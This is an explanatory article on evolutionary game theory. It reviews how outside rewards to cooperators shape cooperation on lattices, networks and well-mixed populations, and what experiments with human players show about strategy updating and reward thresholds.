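If contributing to the reward is voluntary, some players can cooperate and collect rewards without paying for anyone else's. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, simulated defectors, ordinary cooperators and rewarding cooperators on a square lattice. Groups of five play the public goods game, with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of r. Each rewarding cooperator also pays to reward every other cooperator in the group. A cooperator receives the full reward when the other four players are all rewarding cooperators.

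With r = 2, a contributor gets back 0.4 of her contribution, so her net cost is 0.6. The table shows which types survive as the full reward rises, with the cost of giving it set at only 0.01.

| Full reward | Surviving types |
|---|---|
| Very small | Defectors |
| Slightly larger | Defectors and rewarding cooperators |
| Larger, up to 0.775 | Rewarding cooperators |
| 0.775 to 0.873 | All three |
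| Above 0.873 | Both kinds of cooperator |

A reward just below 0.775 eliminates defectors, but a slightly larger one brings them back. The larger reward lets ordinary cooperators survive near rewarding cooperators, and they do better than their neighbors because they receive rewards without giving any. When ordinary cooperators spread too far from the rewarding cooperators, they lose the rewards and defectors replace them. Rewarding cooperators then replace the defectors, and the cycle begins again. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to predators and prey, where helping the prey can benefit the predators.

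The effect is stronger at r = 3.5, although contributing then costs only 0.3. When giving the full reward costs 0.05, defectors recover to as much as 19% of the population. The higher return helps ordinary cooperators, which gives defectors more players to exploit. At r = 4.4, where some cooperation survives even without rewards, the reversal disappears. When giving the reward costs 0.01, the share of defectors falls steadily as the reward rises and reaches zero at a reward of 0.58.

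Rewards funded from outside the population avoid this cycle because no cooperator has to fund them. If cooperators do fund them, the scheme depends on the lattice to survive. When everyone meets everyone, ordinary cooperators always earn more than rewarding ones and replace them, so the rewards end. On the lattice, rewarding cooperators can survive in compact clusters, where they give most of their rewards to one another.

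## Paying fewer cooperators, and stopping the reward

A payer who rewards every cooperator in every round spends the most once everyone cooperates. She can save by paying only some cooperators, or by stopping the reward once cooperation is established. The savings depend on who meets whom. They can be very large on a square lattice, but in a donation game where everyone meets everyone, cooperation needs continuing support.

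### Paying until enough people cooperate

*Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) studies a payer who rewards every cooperator when there are M or fewer and pays nothing when there are more. Each player plays against all the others, and players copy strategies by pairwise comparison.

If random changes of strategy are rare, the long-run share of cooperators depends on the payoff gap averaged over all mixtures, from one cooperator to N − 1. A bonus that applies in only M of these mixtures must therefore be (N − 1)/M times as large as one that applies in all of them. In the donation game, a target share ω requires

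μ ≥ [(N − 1)c + b + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β]/M.

For 100 players with b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and a target of 99%, the required bonus is 1.48 if it applies in every mixture of cooperators and defectors. It rises to 2.94 with a cut-off of 50 and to 4.90 with a cut-off of 30.

The lowest cut-off that meets the target is not the cheapest. The table gives the same model's expected cost for a bonus of 5. As in the earlier calculations, this is the cost from one random change until all players have the same strategy again.

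| Pay while cooperators number at most | Long-run share by the formula | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 8.6 million |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 738,000 |
| 90 | over 99.9% | 174,000 |
| 99 | over 99.9% | 239,000 |

With a cut-off of 30, cooperators have the advantage below 30 and defectors have it above. The population therefore stays in a mixture, with a little under 40 cooperators on average, for more than a million updates before one type takes over. If one update in 10,000 is a random change, the population spends over 90% of its time in that mixture, so the 99% in the table is misleading. A cut-off of 90 leaves only nine players to convert without the reward, which soon happens by chance. It also avoids paying 91 to 99 cooperators while the last few defectors slowly disappear.

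Han and Tran-Thanh find that an intermediate cut-off is cheapest for β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 1, the payer does best to keep paying until the last defector is gone, because players copy higher earners too reliably for chance to eliminate any remaining defectors once payments stop.

Duong and colleagues analyze the extreme case in which a cooperator receives the reward only when she is the only one in the population. They prove that the expected cost in this case always rises with the size of the reward, so the smallest sufficient reward is the cheapest. As selection becomes very strong, the cost of any reward above break-even grows without limit, because the reward attracts a second cooperator, the payer stops, one of the two switches back, and the payer has to start paying again.

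In a very large population, the share that cooperates settles at the cut-off. If strategies spread in proportion to the payoff gap, the payer must pay for a fraction c/μ of the time to hold cooperation there, at an average cost of c per cooperator. The payer saves money only because fewer people cooperate, since the average cost of each cooperator doesn't change.

### Paying where cooperators meet defectors

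On a lattice, the payer can also use information about each player's neighbours. Han, Lynch and colleagues, in *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies*, compared global and local payment schemes on a 100 by 100 lattice. A global scheme pays all cooperators when their total number is at or below a cut-off. A local scheme pays a cooperator only if the number of her cooperating neighbours is at or below a cut-off.

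The simulations used Nowak and May's payoffs, with T = 1.8 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise. Half the players cooperated at the start, and each player copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. Reward amounts are per cooperator per round.

With a reward of 4.5, low global cut-offs made cooperation rise and fall in cycles. Payments raised cooperation above the cut-off and then stopped, so cooperation fell and payments resumed. High cooperation required a cut-off above 85% of the population, and full cooperation generally required one close to 100%.

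The local scheme used a reward of 5.5. When only cooperators with two or fewer cooperating neighbours received it, cooperation settled at a partial level and the reward had to be paid every round. When cooperators with three or fewer received it, meaning every cooperator next to at least one defector, the whole population soon cooperated. Spending fell as cooperation spread, because fewer cooperators had a defecting neighbour. Under a scheme that paid all cooperators, spending rose until the last defector switched.

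The local scheme needs a somewhat larger reward than paying every cooperator does. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4T, and a neighbouring cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 plus the reward. Paying every cooperator therefore works when the reward is above 4T − 3, or 4.2 in this example. Under the local scheme, some defectors who earn 4T are next to paid cooperators with only two cooperating neighbours, which raises the threshold to 4T − 2, or 5.2. Between these thresholds, the local scheme can get stuck in a cycle, and paying every cooperator costs less.

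Han and colleagues also tried noisy copying, in which a player compares herself with one random neighbour and sometimes copies a lower earner. This randomness broke up the repeating patterns, and a reward of 3 was enough for full cooperation, although reaching it took longer. The local scheme cost about 220,000 in total, and the global scheme cost 2.1 million.

If the payer can see what each player earns, she can pay a cooperator slightly more than the amount by which the cooperator's best-paid defecting neighbour outearns them. A more elaborate version pays enough extra to get the defectors to cooperate too. Both schemes were only slightly cheaper than the simple local one, so the payer can get most of the saving just by counting defecting neighbours.

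Nguyen and colleagues repeated the lattice comparison with social welfare as a second goal. For a population with over 90% cooperators, the local scheme was cheapest at a reward of about 2.6, while welfare was highest at about 3.0.

#### The same rule in the donation game

With b = 1, c = 0.2 and a reward just above b + 4c = 1.8, a diamond of cooperators grows from a single player on the donation-game lattice. Under the local rule, only the players on the edge of the diamond are paid, because only they have defecting neighbours. They recruit the next layer, and after that round all their neighbours cooperate, so they receive no further reward.

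Each player except the last to switch therefore receives the reward in exactly one round. Converting 10,000 players costs about 9,999 × 1.8, or 18,000. Paying every cooperator in every round would cost about 900,000 and still take 100 rounds, because the interior cooperators keep cooperating without a reward.

The local rule also corrects later mistakes. If one player in a fully cooperative lattice defects by mistake, her four neighbours each receive 1.8, she copies one of them, and payment stops after a total of 7.2. A scheme that pays everyone would spend about 18,000 in that round. The calculation assumes that the payer can see each player's neighbourhood and that players copy the best-paid neighbour without error.

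### Choosing whom to pay on uneven networks

When some players have many more neighbours than others, it is harder to choose which cooperators to reward. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation* (2023) compares reward schemes for the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, based on total cooperation, a player's number of neighbours, or cooperation in the player's neighbourhood. The best scheme depends on how unequal the numbers of neighbours are and on how often a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, warns that rewards can backfire by leaving cooperators open to exploitation.

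*Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations* (Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues, 2025) examines who should receive a single payment at the start. Its game involves social norms and is not a plain prisoner's dilemma. Each person chooses between an old and a new product, has a personal preference, and gains 0.5 for every neighbour who makes the same choice. One payment can be enough because the new choice can sustain itself once enough neighbours have switched.

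The payment only makes up for the person's initial reluctance to switch. Suppose two people both prefer the new product by 1, but one has 10 neighbours and the other has 100. If nobody else has switched, the first needs a payment of 4 and the second a payment of 49. Afterwards, the first will switch back unless more than 4 of her neighbours switch, and the second will switch back unless more than 49 do.

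A hub can influence many people, but costs more to reward and faces more pressure to return to the old choice. People at the edge of the network cost less and are more likely to stick with the change, but they influence fewer others. The payer therefore has to balance how many rewarded people keep cooperating against how many unrewarded people they persuade to join them.

In simulations with 1,000 people, Mittal and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to get 90% of them to adopt a new product. If the payer knew only the network, paying hubs was cheapest when resistance to the product was high, and paying people with few neighbours was cheapest when most people already leaned towards it. If the payer knew only people's preferences, paying those most willing to change worked best. In many cases this was also the best choice overall, because willing people need smaller payments and are less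 likely to switch back.

Two variations support this explanation. When people could not return to the old product, hubs became the best target in more cases. When people with similar preferences mostly knew one another, paying the willing ones often failed to spread the product to the rest, and paying resistant or randomly chosen people could be cheaper.

These results do not carry over directly to the donation game, where a player saves c per interaction by defecting, however many of her neighbours cooperate. Getting her neighbours to cooperate therefore does not remove her own incentive to return to defecting.

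A payer can also distinguish between kinds of cooperator. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some cooperators spend their own money to reward other cooperators or punish defectors. Subsidising these players raised both cooperation and welfare substantially, while subsidising ordinary cooperators had little effect. The second finding cannot hold for large subsidies when everyone meets everyone, because any subsidy above the cost of cooperating makes ordinary cooperators earn more than defectors.

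### Rewards that adjust as cooperation spreads

Instead of switching between full payment and none, a payer can raise the reward when cooperation falls and lower it when cooperation rises. Hua and Liu (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games*, model a shared fund that moves between a minimum and a maximum in this way. For a share x of cooperators, the direction of change depends on

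u(1 − x) − x,

where u determines how strongly the payer reacts to defectors. The fund stops changing when x = u/(1 + u), so u = 2 leads to two thirds cooperating.

In one example, groups of five play a public goods game in which contributing costs a player 0.4 more than it returns. The fund can vary from 0.5 to 3 per group and settles at about 1.34, with two thirds of the players cooperating. The payer does not need to know the cost in advance, because the fund keeps adjusting until two thirds cooperate.

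Hua and Liu also report that the minimum reward can sustain full cooperation, but only when it is large enough. In their example, the minimum is 2.5 per group, while a constant fund of 2 would cover the net cost of all five players. Adjusting the reward saves the payer from having to keep paying the maximum, but it does not lower the amount needed for full cooperation.

The shared fund helps the system settle because each cooperator's share shrinks as others join. A fixed bonus in a large donation-game population lacks this stabilizing effect. Under the same adjustment rule, cooperation keeps growing until the bonus has fallen to c, by which time the fraction of cooperators has overshot its target. The bonus then falls below c, cooperation declines past the target, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

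*Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to a combination of punishment and reward that gets stronger when defection spreads. As enforcement changes, the population's game can shift between a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a snowdrift game and a harmony game. Relaxing enforcement may therefore change the kind of game as well as the size of the incentive.

### Why a cluster can survive without the reward

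On the square lattice, cooperation can outlast the reward. Jiménez and colleagues show this for the diamond by comparing the players around its edge after payment stops.

Each cooperator on the edge has a neighbour further inside who is surrounded by cooperators and, without the reward, earns 4b − 4c. The best-paid defectors outside earn 2b. The cooperators on the edge copy the highest earner they can see, so they keep cooperating if

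4b − 4c > 2b, which means c < b/2.

The defectors outside do not switch either, because the cooperators they can see earn less than they do. The diamond stops growing but does not shrink.

With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the inner cooperator earns 2.4 and the defector 2, so cooperators at the edge keep cooperating. Even a diamond of five cooperators survives, since its centre has four cooperating neighbours. At c = 0.7, the inner cooperator earns only 1.2, and those at the edge switch to defecting. A diamond then loses one layer per round, so one with 1,013 cooperators disappears in 23 rounds.

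The condition c < b/2 depends on players copying the neighbour with the highest payoff. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation on a large lattice survives without a reward only if c < b/4, and under pairwise comparison it does not survive for any c > 0.

### What one defector can do

A surviving diamond is still vulnerable to a defector who appears inside it. A defector outside its edge touches at most two cooperators, but one in the middle of a cooperative area touches four and earns 4b, so all her neighbours copy her, whatever the cost c. How far defection then spreads depends on c, and Jiménez and colleagues distinguish three outcomes.

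| Cost | Outcome without a reward | Example with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below b/4 | Defection stops at five players | c = 0.2 |
| Between b/4 and b/2 | Defectors form a cross with jagged edges | c = 0.4 |
| Above b/2 | Everyone defects | c = 0.7 |

The payoffs explain the boundaries. A defector at the tip of the growing group has three cooperating neighbors and earns 3b, while one on its sloping side has two and earns 2b. Nearby cooperators compare these payoffs with the 4b − 4c earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

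If c is below b/4, the cooperator's payoff of 4b − 4c is more than 3b, and the group cannot grow beyond five. If c is between b/4 and b/2, the payoff is less than 3b but more than 2b, so the tips advance while the long sides stay in place, which produces the arms of the cross. If c is above b/2, the sides advance too.

A population can therefore resist defectors at its borders and still lose cooperators to a single defector in the middle. Even when the cost is low, the five defectors do not switch back without a reward, so defectors accumulate if mistakes keep happening in new places.

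### Switching off the reward

Jiménez and colleagues tested what happens when the reward stops. They placed 100 cooperators at random on a 100 by 100 lattice, paid out a shared fund for 100 rounds, and then stopped paying. They used b = 1, three costs, and funds worth 10% or 50% of the amount needed to cover everyone's cost.

| Cost | After a fund worth 10% | After a fund worth 50% |
|---|---|---|
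| 0.2 | Pattern survives | Pattern survives |
| 0.4 | Pattern survives | Cooperation falls from nearly 100% to about 60% |
| 0.7 | Cooperation disappears | Cooperation disappears |

At the medium cost, the larger fund produced more cooperation, but the pattern was less likely to survive once the reward stopped. The larger fund had filled almost the whole lattice with cooperators, leaving defectors isolated or in thin lines, and the reward kept these defectors from spreading. Without the reward, an isolated defector earned 4 while the highest-earning cooperators earned 2.4, so the defector's neighbours copied her. The smaller fund had left separate patches of cooperators, and the defectors outside these patches had fewer cooperating neighbours and earned less.

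The payer could avoid much of this loss by converting the remaining defectors before stopping the reward. That takes a reward above 4c + b, or 2.6 per round at this cost. Paying all 10,000 players that much would take a fund of about 26,000, but paying only the four neighbours of each isolated defector would cost about 10.4 per defector.

The arrangement of cooperators matters more than their number. Jiménez and colleagues also started with no reward and about 90% of players cooperating, with the cooperators placed at random. Cooperation fell by half at the low cost and practically disappeared at the medium cost, so a payer cannot tell from a 90% cooperation rate alone whether it is safe to stop the reward.

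### When everyone meets everyone

In a donation-game population where everyone meets everyone, cooperators cannot protect themselves from defectors by clustering together. Once the bonus drops below the break-even point, c + b/(N − 1), defectors earn more than cooperators however many players cooperate. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 1, cutting the bonus from 1.10 to 0.94 therefore reduces the long-run share of cooperators from over 99.9% to under 0.1%, provided random changes of strategy are rare.

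In a large population under pairwise comparison, with c = 1 and β = 1, we calculate that stopping the bonus completely lowers cooperation from 99% to 50% in about ten updates per player, and to 1% in about ten more. If the payer instead cuts the bonus to 0.9, cooperation takes about 92 updates per player to fall to 50%.

In the plain donation game, the payer can reduce the bonus only to the threshold. Other games allow larger cuts. If the gain from defecting is smaller against a cooperator than against a defector, a population can keep cooperating with a smaller reward than it needed to start cooperating. Tit-for-tat players who meet repeatedly may need no reward once they are common enough.

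### Signs that the reward stopped too early

The ratio of cooperators to defectors shows a decline in cooperation much sooner than the share of cooperators does. In the example with a bonus of 0.9, the ratio falls by about 5% per update from the start. The share falls only from 99% to 95% during the first 33 updates per player, which could pass for ordinary variation, even though the number of defectors grows fivefold over the same period.

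On a lattice, some early losses of cooperators are harmless. At low cost, a single defector converts its four neighbours, and the group of five then stops growing. If such groups keep growing, the cost is too high for the population to contain them without help. Branches of defectors extending into cooperative areas suggest a medium cost, and the decline may level off. If the borders of cooperative clusters retreat everywhere, the reward has to resume before the clusters disappear.

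Before stopping the reward, the payer can check for isolated defectors surrounded by cooperators. If there are any, the reward may be holding back defection without having removed it. At medium cost, defection spreads from these players once payment ends.

Where payments start and stop automatically, repeated rises and falls in cooperation show that the cut-off is too low. In a one-off scheme that relies on social norms, the warning sign is that people who were paid return to their old behaviour before their neighbours have changed. The total number of adopters can hide this for a while if new adopters replace those who slip back, so the payer needs to track the people who were paid and their neighbours separately.

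## Checking how real players respond

For a fixed bonus, the calculated threshold ranges from c − b/k to slightly more than c per interaction, depending on how players change strategy. Experiments with people only partly support the lower figure. Cooperation lasted on small rings when b/c was greater than k, as expected from the lower threshold. But on lattices, players responded mainly to what their neighbours did, and only weakly, if at all, to what they earned.

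### When b/c is greater than k

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested the death-birth rule that cooperation succeeds when b/c is greater than k. They placed players on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on either side, so each player had k = 2, 4 or 6 neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. After every round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

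In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high when players kept the same neighbours and declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and tested all nine combinations of b/c and k, with four groups of about 24 people for each. Games lasted 15 rounds. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when b/c was greater than k, but kept falling when b/c was equal to k or smaller. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c was greater than k, and in those games defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators.

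Nobody received an outside reward in these experiments, but a bonus for cooperating changes the payoffs in the same way as a lower cost. With b = 20, c = 10 and k = 2, b/c equals k, and cooperation should decline. A bonus of 5 points per neighbour would reduce the net cost to 5 and raise the ratio to 4, where cooperation should last. This assumes people respond to a bonus as they would to a lower cost.

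### Experiments where cooperation declined

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 biology students play in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice for 25 rounds. About 70% cooperated at first, but cooperation then declined, and keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a larger lattice with eight neighbours each. Cooperation fell from over 50% to about 20%. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed 625 people on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with between two and 16 neighbours each. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% in both groups.

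Rand and colleagues point out that b/c was too low in most earlier experiments. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions*, therefore chose payoffs that give b/c = 5 with four neighbours. Cooperation among their 144 participants, who played in groups of 16, still fell from 50% to about 30%. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that the rule may need revision.

However, b/c > k is the rule for very large populations. In small groups, Chen's formula gives a much higher critical ratio. The table compares this critical ratio with the actual ratio in each experiment. Two experiments used payoffs of T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, for which the equivalent of b/c is 17/3, or 5.67.

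| Experiment | Players per group | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Critical ratio | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, students | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Lasted |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Lasted |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Lasted |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Declined |
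| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Declined |

The 2020 experiment is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because its groups of 16 needed a ratio of 7. The experiment on a lattice of 625 players is the real exception to the theory. Rand and colleagues object that it had only one group on each network and that its high-school students may have experimented more than older players would.

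A player who experiments by switching to defection for no apparent reason can break up a cluster of cooperators. In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was greater than k. At that rate of random switching, the required b/c is, in theory, 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. A high enough rate would raise the required b/c above 5.67, which could explain the result on the large lattice.

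### Whether players copy success

In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, 62% of players' choices initially matched the strategy of the highest earner they could see. Players had only two strategies to choose from, so many choices would match by chance even if no one copied.

To test whether players copied their best-paid neighbour, Grujić and colleagues moved each player's whole sequence of choices to a random place on the lattice, and repeated this a thousand times. More than 70% of the real choices matched the best-paid neighbour's, but the shuffled choices matched about as often. In questionnaires afterwards, no player said they had copied the best-paid neighbour.

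A player's own previous choice and the number of neighbours who had cooperated predicted the player's next choice better. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, but those who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and sometimes less. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Some players hardly responded to their neighbours. By the second lattice game, 69 of the 169 defected always or most of the time.

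A response to earnings is hard to separate from a response to cooperation, because the number of cooperators around a player affects what everyone there earns. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reanalysed the three lattice experiments from 2010 and 2012 in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014). In the data from groups of 16, players seemed more likely to switch when a neighbour who had chosen differently earned more. This pattern disappeared when the researchers compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Simulated players who ignored earnings and followed the moody rule produced a similar pattern.

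Grujić and Lenaerts tested the effect of earnings more directly, by showing them to 80 participants and hiding them from the other 64. When players could see earnings, each extra point of difference raised the odds of switching by about 7%, compared with 3% when they could not. This suggests that people use information about earnings when they have it. However, seeing earnings did not help cooperation, because defectors usually earned more. The statistical test treats every decision as independent, although each person made 50, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

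*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) offers another explanation for the 2012 data: players weigh their own interest against a wish to conform. Several update rules can fit the same decline in cooperation, so whoever pays the reward cannot tell from the cooperation rate alone which rule players follow.

### What this means for the thresholds

The shape of the network may not matter if players respond only to what their neighbours do. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012) reaches this conclusion for a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators.

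We can see why from a simple equation that Grujić and Lenaerts fitted to their data. When players could see earnings, the probability of cooperating was about 0.18, plus 0.027 for each neighbour who had cooperated and 0.35 if the player had cooperated herself. If a share x of the population cooperates, a player with four neighbours has 4x cooperating neighbours on average, however the cooperators are arranged. The share is therefore steady when

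x = 0.18 + 0.11x + 0.35x,

which gives about 33%, close to what happened in the experiment.

In the same equation, each percentage point that a reward adds to the basic probability of 0.18 raises the long-run share of cooperators by about 1.9 points, because cooperators encourage their neighbours and tend to repeat their own choice. To reach 90% cooperation, the reward would have to raise the basic probability to about 0.48. We can't work out from the experiment how large a reward that would take, since the payoffs never changed.

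The cost of cooperating may matter to players even if their neighbours' earnings do not. Grujić and colleagues compared three experiments, and players surrounded by defectors cooperated much less often in the one where doing so cost them money. The instructions also differed, so the cost may not be the only reason.

The lower threshold could also hold without copying. Rand and colleagues note that when b/c is greater than k, a cooperator has a net gain if at least one neighbour cooperates. Some people may be willing to cooperate whenever they don't lose by it. With a bonus of μ, such a player needs b to be greater than k(c − μ), so the bonus must exceed c − b/k, which is the death-birth threshold. But she must also expect at least one neighbour to cooperate. In a population of defectors, she would need a bonus equal to the full cost, c.

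#### The effect of noise

Random switching limits what any reward can achieve. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, although this figure comes from only 45 cases.

Suppose 25% of players switched strategies at random each round in a large population where everyone meets everyone. Under pairwise comparison, this is equivalent to making half of all updates random choices, and no bonus could raise cooperation above about 71%. If the random switching rate were 5.1% in both directions, the limit would be about 95%.

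Players may switch at random less often once cooperation becomes worthwhile. In the online ring experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time when b/c was too low and 5.1% of the time when it was high enough. A payer should therefore measure random switching again after introducing the reward.

Traulsen and colleagues also estimated the selection intensity, at 1.20 with payoffs measured in euros. Cooperating with four neighbours cost 0.40 euros per round, so the intensity is about 0.5 when payoffs are measured in units of that cost. At that intensity, a player has a 62% chance of copying a neighbour who earned 0.40 euros more than she did. Selection is then too strong for weak-selection formulas to be reliable, but players are still far from always copying the highest earner.

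Defectors were also more reluctant to switch than cooperators. In the curves fitted separately to the two groups, switching is equally likely in both directions only when cooperators earn about 0.60 euros more per round, or one and a half times the cost of cooperating. If a reward only made earnings equal, cooperators would still be more likely to switch than defectors. The 0.60 euro estimate is rough, because defectors rarely saw a cooperator who earned more than they did, and the apparent response to earnings may be a response to cooperation instead.

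### What happens when people receive rewards

In experiments on social dilemmas, rewards usually increase cooperation. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 comparisons between groups with and without an incentive, 33 of them involving rewards. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.70. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person with a reward cooperates more than about 70% of people without one.

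The effect of punishment was 0.70, not significantly different from the effect of rewards. Balliet and colleagues had expected incentives to work less well when they came from an authority than when they came from other players, because people might trust the authority's motives less. They found no such difference, which is encouraging for a scheme run by an outside body. Most of the experiments used small groups, typically of four people, and repeated games typically lasted about ten rounds.

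Results varied so widely that a new experiment could plausibly find that a reward lowers cooperation (the 90% prediction interval for rewards runs from −0.27 to 1.29). The average combines rewards of different sizes, so it cannot be used to tell whether cooperation rises sharply when the reward passes a particular multiple of the cost. Testing that would require varying only the reward, from below the predicted threshold to above it. The ring experiments come closest, but they changed b and k and paid no reward.

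#### When a small payment is worse than none

In *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) tested how small payments affect effort. Students in Israel received 60 shekels for answering questions from an IQ test. Some received nothing more, while others also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. Those offered 0.1 shekels did worse than those offered nothing extra, and those offered 1 or 3 did best.

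Another of their experiments was closer to cooperation. Zviran's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay At All*, a consultancy's summary, describes 180 schoolchildren who collected for charity from house to house. Payment reduced the amount they collected, although children who were paid more collected more than those who were paid less.

One explanation is that the payment changes what people think the task is about. As Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe this view, students who get only a fixed fee may feel they have already been paid to do their best. Students offered a small payment per answer may instead conclude that each answer is worth very little.

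According to a reply quoted by Decision Science News, differences between individuals were as large as the effect of pay. The median student answered 24 questions correctly when paid 0.1 shekels each and 37 when paid 1 shekel, a difference of 13. Among the students paid 1 shekel, the lower and upper quartiles were also 13 apart, at 28 and 41. In a small pilot, a difference between people could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

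Later work suggests that the effect depends on the task and the people. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, concludes that incentives and people's own motivation do not necessarily work against each other. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while motivation better predicted how well they did it. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, tested whether payment is more likely to displace motivation in people who start out highly motivated.

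A reward is most likely to reduce cooperation when it is below the full cost of cooperating. Suppose cooperating costs 1, but a player's wish to help is worth 0.4 to her, so she acts as if it costs 0.6. If any payment removes that wish, a bonus of 0.3 leaves her with a cost of 0.7, and she is less likely to cooperate than before. A bonus above 1 covers the cost even if she no longer wants to help. A payer who estimates the cost from how people behave without a reward may therefore set the reward too low.

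### Running a pilot

A payer can find out which threshold applies by running a small trial before the full scheme. The trial should have the same network and group size as the scheme and give players the same information. It should also include several separate groups, because players within a group influence one another.

1. Run the game without a reward and record every player's choices and earnings. About 50 rounds is a sensible length, since cooperation on the 169-player lattice took about 25 rounds to settle.

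2. Measure the noise by counting how often players switch when all their neighbours have made the same choice as they have. Count cooperators and defectors separately.

3. Find out what players respond to. Compare players who have the same number of cooperating neighbours but see different earnings, and check the result against shuffled data. It also helps to hide earnings in some groups. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends varying the available information in this way, because players can evaluate their own results without knowing what others earned, but cannot copy success without that knowledge.

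4. Compute the threshold. If players copy successful neighbours, use the formula for the update rule that best fits their choices. If players respond mainly to their own costs or to their neighbours' choices, start from c. Because of random switching, treat either figure as a minimum.

5. Test one reward below the threshold and one above it, assigning groups at random, and keep some groups without a reward in case the smaller one does harm. Judge the result by the later rounds, because many people cooperate at first even without a reward.

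For example, players could be placed in groups of 24, with four neighbours each, b = 20 points and c = 10. The critical ratio under death-birth updating is 5.5, so the bonus must exceed 10 − 20/5.5, or about 6.4 points per neighbour. The payer could test this prediction with bonuses of 4 and 9, which would give each cooperator 16 and 36 points per round. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is about 10.9 and both bonuses should fail, so the payer would test 9 and 13 instead. If 9 fails and 13 works, the payer should plan on a bonus per neighbour at least equal to the full cost of cooperating.
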